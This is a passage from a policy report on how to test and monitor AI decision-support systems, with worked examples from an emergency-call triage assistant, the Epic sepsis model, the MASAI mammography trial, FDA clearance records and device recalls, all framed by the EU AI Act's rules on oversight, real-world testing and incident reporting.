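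Some people also gain more from the advice than others. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians for a diagnosis before and after they saw a model's output. Less experienced physicians improved, but specialists did not. When the model had missed the correct diagnosis, physicians' answers often failed to improve or got worse. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

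### Better than the person, or better than the system?

In two trials, doctors found more cancers or precancerous growths with AI than without it. According to Sánchez, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported mammography and 5.0 with standard double reading, and AI cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without.

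These results are good reasons to use the systems, but they don't show how much the doctors' review contributed, because neither comparison includes the AI working alone. A deployer deciding whether to buy a system should compare staff who have it with staff who don't. To find out whether oversight works, the deployer has to compare staff using the system with the system working alone.

People working with an AI system can perform worse than the system does alone. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians failed to benefit, but they may have asked poor questions or rejected good advice.

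According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. It also reduced performance where the AI was better than the person and improved it where the AI was not. The finding counts against assuming that a human check improves every system, and it agrees with the arithmetic, in which a more accurate system makes it harder for a reviewer to add anything. It is no argument against AI assistance, because a combination can do worse than the better partner and still beat an unaided person.

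### Green's objection

In 2022 Ben Green, a critic of government algorithms, argued from such evidence that rules requiring human oversight rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job, and therefore "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). An agency can adopt a bad system, point to the official who signs off each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require the institution to justify and evaluate an algorithm before adopting it, and to obtain democratic approval.

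Wilson and colleagues also identify a legal incentive for nominal human review. Some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated means, so an organisation may avoid them by adding a reviewer in name only.

This objection applies less to the AI Act than to the policies Green had in mind. Adding a reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk list, and under Article 14, oversight is a further protection against risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. But a provider could still use oversight to explain away a poor test result. If the assistant misclassifies one cardiac arrest in fifty, saying that a trained call-taker makes the final decision is an adequate answer only if the provider can show how many of those errors call-takers catch.

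Defenders of oversight reply that it fails because organisations do it badly, and that they could do it better. The evidence for their remedies is mixed:

- A better interface could help people see when to doubt the system. Dratsch, in an article by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, suggests showing the probability of each output. The clinicians in the knee experiment saw such a figure and had a warning about low values, yet most of the misleading advice they followed was in the low-confidence range. In a randomised survey of hospital clinicians, JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), image-based explanations did not undo the harm from biased AI advice.
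- Training seems necessary, because an overseer who doesn't know a system's typical failures cannot look for them. The trial with 44 trained physicians suggests that it is not sufficient.
- Time and authority are easy to promise and expensive to provide. Faas and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. *Check the box!*, an experiment on preselecting job applicants with AI, found that the quality of decisions depended on how thoroughly people verified the output.
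- Reviewers could commit to their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a teaching method that requires this of trainee doctors. In a call centre, it would mean assessing every waiting caller twice, which would defeat the purpose of the assistant.

Selective review is more promising because it gives overseers fewer cases and more time for each. Suppose the improved assistant, with its 100 errors in 10,000 calls, sends a call-taker only the 1,000 calls it rates as least certain, and these contain 60 of the errors. At the old rates, the call-taker corrects 24 errors and adds 19, leaving 95 overall instead of the 258 left by reviewing every call. If the extra time raises detection from 40% to 70%, 77 errors remain. However, nobody checks the other 9,000 calls, which still contain 40 errors, and the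 method depends on the assistant giving low certainty ratings to the calls it gets wrong.

Researchers have also tested a related idea, hiding the AI's least reliable advice, though so far mainly in simulations. In the knee experiment, they estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7% of the misleading cases and lost 3.2% of the corrections. Total errors would have fallen by 8.6%, but this estimate may be optimistic because the researchers used the same data to choose which diagnoses to hide. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports that hiding poor predictions helped when the human outperformed the model, but that showing every prediction was preferable when the model was better.

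Good design can improve oversight, as Green's critics argue and the knee experiment suggests, but Green is right about who should have to prove that it does. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps the existing reviews, found that they mostly recommend remedies without evaluating how well those remedies work.

### Testing oversight before release

A tester can observe a person's ability to override a system by planting known errors and counting how many the person finds. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues instead that this ability can't be seen in the system's output, and that regulators can observe only procedures, such as who received training. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many deployers point to an organisational chart, which is even weaker evidence, and assume that is enough.

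For the call assistant, the company could recruit 50 call-takers and have each handle 200 simulated calls over several shifts. Testers would plant 100 wrong rankings among the 10,000 calls, an average of two per person, which is rare enough that nobody comes to expect them. Planting errors in 30% of cases, as Dratsch and colleagues did, needs far fewer calls but may change how people behave. If the call-takers correct 40 of the 100 errors, the usual margin of error on that 40% is about 10 percentage points, and somewhat more if a few careless people account for many of the misses.

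The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, including emergencies ranked too low and minor cases ranked too high. Some should be in the transcript, such as "now breathing" for "not breathing". Even an alert call-taker cannot catch such a mistake by reading only the transcript. If call-takers miss many of these errors, that is a reason to change the screen, perhaps by adding a button that plays the caller's own words.

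Testers should run the same calls with the assistant alone, call-takers alone, and both together. While the call-takers work alone, the assistant can rank the calls in the background, as in the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, so that testers can see which mistakes people make without its help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. The same rule would separate call-takers who follow the assistant's wrong ranking from those who reject it and make a different mistake.

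The report should give three results: the share of planted errors that call-takers corrected, the share of correct rankings they wrongly changed, and the time they took. The company can put the first two into the formula with the assistant's error rate, then repeat the calculation for life-threatening calls alone. Time needs a separate limit because a delay in an emergency queue affects every caller still waiting, whereas a consultation that lasts 10.7% longer matters little in a doctor's surgery. Call-takers' opinions of the assistant cannot replace these figures, because the clinicians in the knee experiment did not realise they were being misled.

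The company should set the pass marks in advance, as it must for its other tests under Article 9. It should treat the result as a best case, because people tend to pay more attention when they know they are being tested. If the call-takers fail, the company can redesign the screen, limit review to uncertain calls, or stop counting oversight as a safeguard and require the assistant to meet the safety limit without it. Each call centre should then repeat a shorter version of the test with its own staff and usual workload. If a centre later halves its night shift, its result no longer applies to nights.

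## What does use in real conditions show, before and after release?

Call-takers who do well in a simulated shift may behave differently on an ordinary night, and a simulation involves no real patients. Replaying old records from another site is the least risky form of field validation. A randomised trial, the most informative form, can show whether people are better off with the system, but it may need thousands of participants.

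### Past data from another site

A company can run its system on patient records from a site that had no part in developing it, then compare the outputs with what happened. This shows whether the system stays accurate with different patients, equipment and record-keeping. The outputs don't affect anyone's care, so the main risk is to privacy.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply outside the setting where it was developed. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing medical prediction systems, cites a model that predicts severe bleeding after birth. The model had performed well in development, but its AUROC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Refitting the model to local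 data raised its AUROC to 0.75.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case is a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supplied by Epic, a US company whose patient-record software many hospitals use. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model with little independent evidence of its accuracy.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the AUROC was 0.63 and that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while producing alerts for 18% of all stays. Picking 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of cases, so the 33% it caught was not much better than chance. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. Staff who get seven false alarms for every real one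 may well start to ignore the alerts.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a correct prediction. Epic had trained the model on sepsis as hospitals recorded it for billing, and its inputs included signs that doctors already suspected an infection, such as an order for antibiotics. Wong and colleagues defined the onset of sepsis by clinical criteria and, in their main analysis, counted only scores from before onset.

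In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured how timing affected the model's accuracy. With data from the whole hospital stay, the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with data only from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with data only from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. However accurate an alert looks in the records, it is of little use if it arrives after the doctor has begun to act. The company behind the emergency-call assistant could make the same mistake by testing it on call records that include notes the call-taker added later.

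Epic revised the model in 2022–2023. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The 2021 figures are therefore weak evidence about the current version. Local training produces a somewhat different model in each hospital, so a good result at one hospital is not enough to show that the model works at another.

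Two hospitals using the same model can get different alerts if they choose different thresholds. In 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that moving the threshold changed up to 49.1% of a model's decisions. A validation report should therefore state the threshold, and a hospital that changes it should not rely on the earlier validation result.

### Silent running

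In silent running, the assistant ranks live calls without showing staff the rankings, and the company later compares them with what the ambulance crews found. This can reveal faults that tests on tidy old records miss, such as a transcript that arrives ten seconds too late to affect the queue.

Silent running also keeps the system from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. Once staff act on alerts, a correct warning may lead to prompt treatment that keeps the patient from getting worse, and the alert then looks like a false alarm.

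The test adds no medical risk, but it creates an ethical problem if the hidden ranking identifies a cardiac arrest call that nobody has answered yet. The company and the call centre should decide beforehand whether someone will watch the output and step in, although the test is no longer silent if that person steps in often.

### Pilots and staged release

In a supervised pilot, a small group of staff use the output while someone else checks it. A second call-taker could watch the whole queue and pull out any emergency the assistant has ranked too low. The pilot would show how staff react to the list, which silent running cannot show, but would put a limited number of callers at some risk. It would probably make the assistant look safer than it would be in normal use, because most call centres won't pay for a second call-taker after the pilot. The pilot's report should count as failures any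 errors that the second call-taker caught.

A staged release starts in one region and adds others only if the results stay within limits set in advance. Suppose an update sends 1 in 100 life-threatening calls to the bottom of the queue. The company needs about 300 life-threatening calls for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and then another 30 days to find the cause and withdraw the update. In one region with 2,000 life-threatening calls a year, the assistant would handle about 460 of them before the withdrawal and send about 5 to the bottom. If the company had released the update in 20 such regions at once, it would probably have seen the fault within days, but about 36 calls would have gone to the bottom before the withdrawal.

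Under the staged release, the other 19 regions go without a good update for almost two months, because the first 300 calls take that long.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial compares similar groups with and without the system, so it can show whether the system caused an improvement. Because callers share one queue, moving one person up moves another down, so a trial of the assistant should randomise whole shifts or call centres rather than individual callers.

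Such trials need many people. If 10% of callers with life-threatening emergencies now wait more than a minute, the company would need about 3,200 such calls in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. Detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4.5% would take about 28,000 calls in each group. Both figures rise if calls within a shift resemble each other. The Swedish mammography trial included more than 100,000 women, so trials on this scale are possible for common procedures.

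Callers in the assistant's group bear any harm it causes, while the others miss out on any benefit. That is acceptable only while nobody knows whether the assistant is harmful or beneficial, so the trial needs a rule for stopping early. An ordinary release exposes more people to the same uncertainty, usually without a comparison group that could help resolve it.

### Testing under Article 60

Article 60 of the AI Act sets conditions for testing a high-risk system on real people before release. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 60*, which reproduces the text, the provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law does not allow this. A trial could therefore begin before an overworked authority has read the plan.

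The other main safeguards are:

- A trial may last six months, with one extension of up to six more if the provider explains the need to the authority.
- People must give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without a reason and have their data deleted. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, they must first receive clear information about the trial's nature, aims and possible inconvenience.
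- Qualified people must oversee the trial, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.
- The provider must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
- The provider must report serious incidents and reduce the danger at once, or else suspend or end the trial. It is liable for any damage under the usual liability laws.

The authority can also make unannounced inspections, and the provider must tell it the final outcome.

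These rules suit a recruitment tool better than an emergency queue. Someone whose father has just collapsed cannot weigh up a consent form, and the law's exception to consent covers only law enforcement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* notes that the Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the testing, but it is unclear whether this includes a caller whom the assistant ranks. If it does, a live trial in an ambulance call centre may be impossible under these rules. The rule on reversing outputs only partly protects callers, because a call-taker can move someone back up the list but cannot restore lost time.

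The time limit also restricts what a trial can prove. In a region with 2,000 life-threatening calls a year, six months without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and a full year would show only that it is below 0.15%. Neither is enough to show that the rate is within the company's limit of 0.1%, so several regions would have to take part.

Article 60, on real-world testing, originally covered only Annex III systems. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended it to products in the main part of Annex I, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each country permit similar trials for cars, aircraft and the other products in the separate part of that annex. The wider rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. But until December 2027, a provider can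 release an Annex III system without any conformity assessment, so it has little reason under the Act to seek approval for a trial first.

It is also unclear which tests need approval. The Act exempts research and testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes common practices near this boundary, such as routing randomly chosen users to a new version or giving selected business customers a private preview. CERRE warns that treating every such test as a regulated trial would be a heavy burden, while a loose reading would weaken the law. The series in which the paper appeared had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lighter burden, but the paper presents both dangers. For high-risk uses, a sensible rule would be to require approval whenever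 the new version can affect what happens to someone, even if the developer calls the trial a preview.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The plan can include trials in real conditions. Every EU country must have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with other countries, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The EU's AI Office may also set one up for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

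Some sandboxes only give legal advice and never test the product, so taking part in one does not show that a product is accurate. If a company mentions its time in a sandbox, a call centre should ask for the test results.

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has run a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock since 2024. Its first phase covered a handful of products and examined problems such as detecting invented statements in generated text, explaining predictions to clinicians and monitoring products in use. Taking part did not amount to approval. The main results were lessons about methods and gaps in guidance, which are useful to a regulator writing rules, but so few products can't show whether sandboxes make AI safer.

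### Monitoring and incident reports

The conditions around an AI system change after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points to shifts in the data, users who adapt to the system's outputs, and unplanned uses. Inputs can also disappear, as when a large US health survey omitted its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol in 2024. Of the seven health datasets that Bellibatlu and colleagues examined, the one from this survey gave the least stable decisions, with up to 64.2% changing when the threshold moved.

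Springlex's *Article 72* requires the provider to actively collect and analyse performance data, from deployers or other sources, throughout the system's lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must write it before release. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which leaves providers of Annex III systems three months before their duties begin.

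For the call assistant, a good plan would include a monthly random sample of calls from the lower half of the queue, with the ambulance crews' findings for each. Complaints alone would miss most errors there. The company should also state in the plan what result would make it suspend the assistant.

One call centre's data will rarely be enough to detect a change in rare errors. If the assistant misplaces 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls, a region with 2,000 such calls a year would average two errors a year. Suppose an update doubles the rate, and the company investigates whenever it finds five or more errors in a year. Even if it found every error, it would have only a 37% chance of noticing the change in the first year. With data from 20 such regions, the expected number of errors would rise from 40 to 80 a year, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Only the provider is likely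 to hold data from so many customers.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and within 15 days at the latest. The limit is 10 days when someone has died. For AI medical devices, the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, limits the duty to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules on reporting injuries.

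### When does an update need a new assessment?

Monitoring leads to updates, which can make the evidence from before release out of date. The Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. It excludes changes in a system that keeps learning if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. US device law has a similar mechanism for planned changes.

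CERRE tries out the definition on a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts to use it for promotions, feeds it staff performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings, that is probably a substantial modification, and the retailer becomes the provider. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the same tool for all its vacancies.
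- It retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts the results between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

The last of these should normally count unless the vendor planned and tested for it. The change of settings is easy to overlook because nobody has touched the code, but it can alter who gets an interview as much as retraining can. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions in June 2026.

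A provider can also reduce the number of future assessments by describing many possible changes in the first one, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. This is reasonable if each planned change comes with limits and a test that the new version must pass. A sentence such as "we may update the model from time to time" should not be enough. When a new assessment is necessary, existing EU product guidance lets the manufacturer reuse tests of anything the change did not affect, so the cost need not be prohibitive.

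The definition works least well for systems that depend on each other. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update from the first system's provider makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives different scores from those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Because it's possible that neither system has undergone a substantial modification, the hospital may be the only party able to notice the problem. It should test the whole chain again after each update.

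Ferrario raises a related problem, that the Act has no test of its own for when two installations count as the same system. A provider that pools results from two call centres needs such a test. If only one centre has a button for playing the caller's own words, its results may be weak evidence about oversight in the other.

### Why monitoring data can mislead

Many errors never reach the records. If a caller at the bottom of the queue dies on a busy night, the staff may blame the workload and never check the ranking. The provider then has no reason to suspect a causal link and files no report. The law may also not cover every incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

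Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much people used each system. Consider two invented assistants:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls handled | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Serious errors | 40 | 10 |
| Share reported | 50% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 2 |
| Reports per 10,000 calls | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Serious errors per 10,000 calls | 1 | 2 |

System B makes twice as many serious errors per call as system A, but its customers report a smaller share of them. A looks ten times as dangerous as B when judged by the number of reports, and about equally dangerous when judged by reports per call. A regulator who sees only the reports cannot tell that B is worse, and may investigate A's company because its customers report errors more reliably.

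A third difficulty is the lack of a comparison. If waiting times fall by 10% in the year after a call centre buys the assistant, the cause could be the assistant, three new call-takers or a mild winter. Once every centre in the country has bought it, no centres without it are left to compare against.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often read data collected to satisfy a regulator as if they came from a study designed to compare systems. Its main example is automated driving, where companies report crashes and test drivers' interventions but operate on different roads and under different conditions. The operator usually holds the best data but also has an interest in the conclusion. Lin and colleagues would still let operators take part in the analysis, because outsiders often lack the information to do it meaningfully. They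 want operators to disclose their definitions and methods, and outsiders to repeat the analysis where possible.

As a remedy, they propose starting with the claim. Before anyone collects data, the evaluator should write down which ability the claim concerns, which outcome will measure it, how much use the data cover, in what conditions, and what the comparison is. The paper argues for this method without testing it, but the order seems right. For example, a call centre that wants to know whether the assistant shortens waits for cardiac arrests has to record those waits before installing it.

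Even complete data may not settle a dispute when there is no agreed criterion. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score was equally accurate for both groups. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that these two standards of fairness conflict when the groups' underlying rates differ. A monitoring plan should therefore specify, before the results arrive, which standard applies.

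### Can monitoring replace evidence before release?

Supporters of earlier release can point out that some faults appear only in use, for instance once staff have grown used to the list. Demanding proof of a very low failure rate could also delay a useful system for years, while callers go on waiting in order of arrival. If the assistant would save ten lives a year, a two-year delay would mean twenty more deaths.

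The objection is that the public would bear the risk of the experiment, usually without knowing about it. Monitoring detects a fault only after it has affected someone, and the Epic model shows how long a weak system can remain in wide use before anyone outside the company publishes a thorough test. Vadlamani and colleagues, who favour much more auditing after release, warn that competition encourages companies to release first and examine the risks later. A company that is allowed to test on its customers has less reason to pay for testing beforehand. The estimate of ten lives a year also needs evidence.

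Whether monitoring can take over from further tests should depend on the fault. It reasonably can when errors are frequent enough to show up quickly, staff can reverse them, and the company can withdraw the system within days. A confusing label on the call-taker's screen meets all three conditions. But the company should have good evidence before the first live call, including from a period of silent running, on whether the system puts cardiac arrests at the bottom of the queue, because that error doesn't reliably meet any of the conditions. Where the remaining uncertainty is too expensive to remove, a staged release with a comparison group is a fairer compromise than a general release with a promise to monitor.

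## What has the clearance of AI medical devices shown?

Medicine has the longest record of regulators deciding how much evidence an AI system needs before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first device on its list of AI products in 1995 and had authorised 1,357 by December 2025. Nearly all reached the market because they resembled an earlier product, and very few have a public trial that measured whether patients did better. Manufacturers have recalled about one device in twenty. Recalls were more common among devices without a clinical study, though the lack of a study may not be the cause.

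### Three routes to the US market

The evidence that the FDA demands depends on a device's risk and on whether something similar is already on sale.

In the FDA's 510(k) route, the manufacturer must show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make it less safe or effective. For software that reads scans, the evidence is often a test on stored images. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but the route does not require a new trial.

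De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. The manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective, and later products can then use it as their predicate. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires clinical evidence that they are safe and effective.

Nearly all AI medical devices take the 510(k) route. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that a University of Bern team examined 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. Of these, 877 had 510(k) clearance and 22 had gone through De Novo, which leaves four for premarket approval.

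The argument for the 510(k) route, that repeating a trial for every near copy of a product would waste money and patients' time, holds only if the original was proven. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) warn in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. Small losses can also add up. Reviewers might accept a product that finds 2 percentage points fewer tumours than its predicate because the difference is within the margin of error. After five such steps, the newest product could be 10 points worse than the first, although each looked equivalent to the one before.

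### Clinical evaluation in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation for every device. The manufacturer collects clinical data on the device's safety, performance and benefits, judges whether the data are sufficient for the intended purpose, and keeps the evaluation up to date after release. The data can come from the manufacturer's own study, publications about an equivalent device, or experience in use. Implants and devices in the highest risk class normally need a clinical investigation, a study on people. For most diagnostic software, a notified body checks the evaluation.

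The EU regulation is stricter on paper than the 510(k) route, because the manufacturer has to make a clinical case for the device itself. But the manufacturer of a moderate-risk AI tool may still be able to rely on stored patient data instead of running a prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. The review *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* found that the regulation does not specify how to study AI devices, and that developers mostly validate them on data resembling the training data, which is weak evidence of how they will perform at a different hospital. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, the first language model to receive the EU's CE mark as a medical device did so in 2025. It answers clinicians' questions from a curated set of guidelines and published literature.

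### How many devices have trial evidence?

The FDA publishes a list of AI devices and a summary of most decisions, so outsiders can study its record. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device on the list up to 5 December 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
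| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcomes as the main result | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient outcomes here include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to live normally. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured something less direct, usually diagnostic accuracy. A tool can be accurate and still not help patients, for example if it finds disease that doctors would have found in time anyway. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants. Only nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, three of them by race or ethnicity and none by language. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

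Abulibdeh and colleagues' method probably misses some trials. Their software took trial numbers from the FDA's summaries of 510(k) decisions, some of which were not accessible. Manufacturers write these summaries at the time of clearance, so they leave out trials that started later. The team also ran automated searches of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and company names together with terms such as "mortality". These searches can miss a paper whose abstract calls the product "an AI system" instead of naming it. The team acknowledges that it did not systematically look for unregistered studies and may have undercounted companies' unpublished ones.

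A thorough count should include the Swedish mammography trial MASAI. The trial is in the registry the team used, and *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a product with FDA clearance. Yet the count contains no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States, so it seems to have left MASAI out. The team knew of the trial, because the introduction to the team's paper cites MASAI's early results.

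The figure of 34 is therefore a minimum. The Bern team read the FDA's documents for 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 505. When the documents stated a study's design, the study had most often used past data. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that 8% of these studies, or about 40, were prospective, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues found 30 prospective trials for a much longer list of devices. A device with no registered trial may still have been tested on patient data.

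The finding about patient outcomes is more reliable. Even if the team had missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the true number would be 30 devices, or 2.2%. Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of outcome trials in *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, after a much wider search on one type of device, AI that measures fatty deposits in the heart's arteries from CT scans. They found good evidence that the measurements predict heart attacks, but no randomised trial that had reported whether using them prevents heart attacks, though one is recruiting. They also cite three small studies in which different companies' products gave systematically different measurements for the same patients.

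Not every device needs an outcome trial. A good accuracy test may be enough for one that only sharpens an image or outlines an organ for a doctor to check. The low total is more worrying for devices whose output decides who gets treatment. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk or autonomy, however, so their count does not show how many of those devices lack a trial.

### MASAI: what strong field evidence looks like

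MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. The earlier results described above showed that AI-supported reading found more cancers with less reading work. They did not show whether the extra cancers mattered, because some tumours found at screening would never have caused harm.

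*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. It addresses that question by counting interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. A screening method that catches more of the dangerous tumours should leave fewer interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

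The MASAI trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded narrowly, since the data are compatible with a rise of up to 18%. It did not show that AI lowers the rate. Proving a reduction as small as the observed one would take about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had. The headline of ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result. The AI group did have fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if AI made no difference.

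AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The increase in cancers found is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it would have appeared even with no change in interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), because screening found more cancers in the AI group.

The result is still very useful for a health service short of radiologists. The women were ordinary participants in a screening programme, the comparison was with normal practice, and the researchers waited two years to see what screening had missed. The evidence covers only one version of one product, used by Swedish radiologists, so a hospital elsewhere would need local checks, but probably not another trial of 100,000 women.

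### Recalls

Recalls are another way to judge clearance decisions. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product that may be faulty, and for software the fix is often an update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. More than half of the 182 were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 over three years old.

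About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This suggests the review before release missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use. The share may be somewhat inflated because many of the devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for those with it.

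A follow-up by another team, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the Bern team's 903 devices and found a similar pattern in the raw figures:

| Type of device | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Documents don't say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
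| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The link between clinical studies and recalls became much weaker once Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. Devices with no information in their documents about whether a study was done had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Ren and colleagues still report an increased risk because their standard was an 80% probability that the effect is real. For a typical scanner with built-in AI and no safety reports, the model's estimated chance of a recall in the first year is 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. The model is designed to pull uncertain effects towards zero, so it may understate the difference.

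### Do missing studies cause recalls?

Tinglong Dai, a researcher on the 2025 study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies is "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The data do not establish this, but it is plausible because a study with patients can expose faults that a laboratory test misses.

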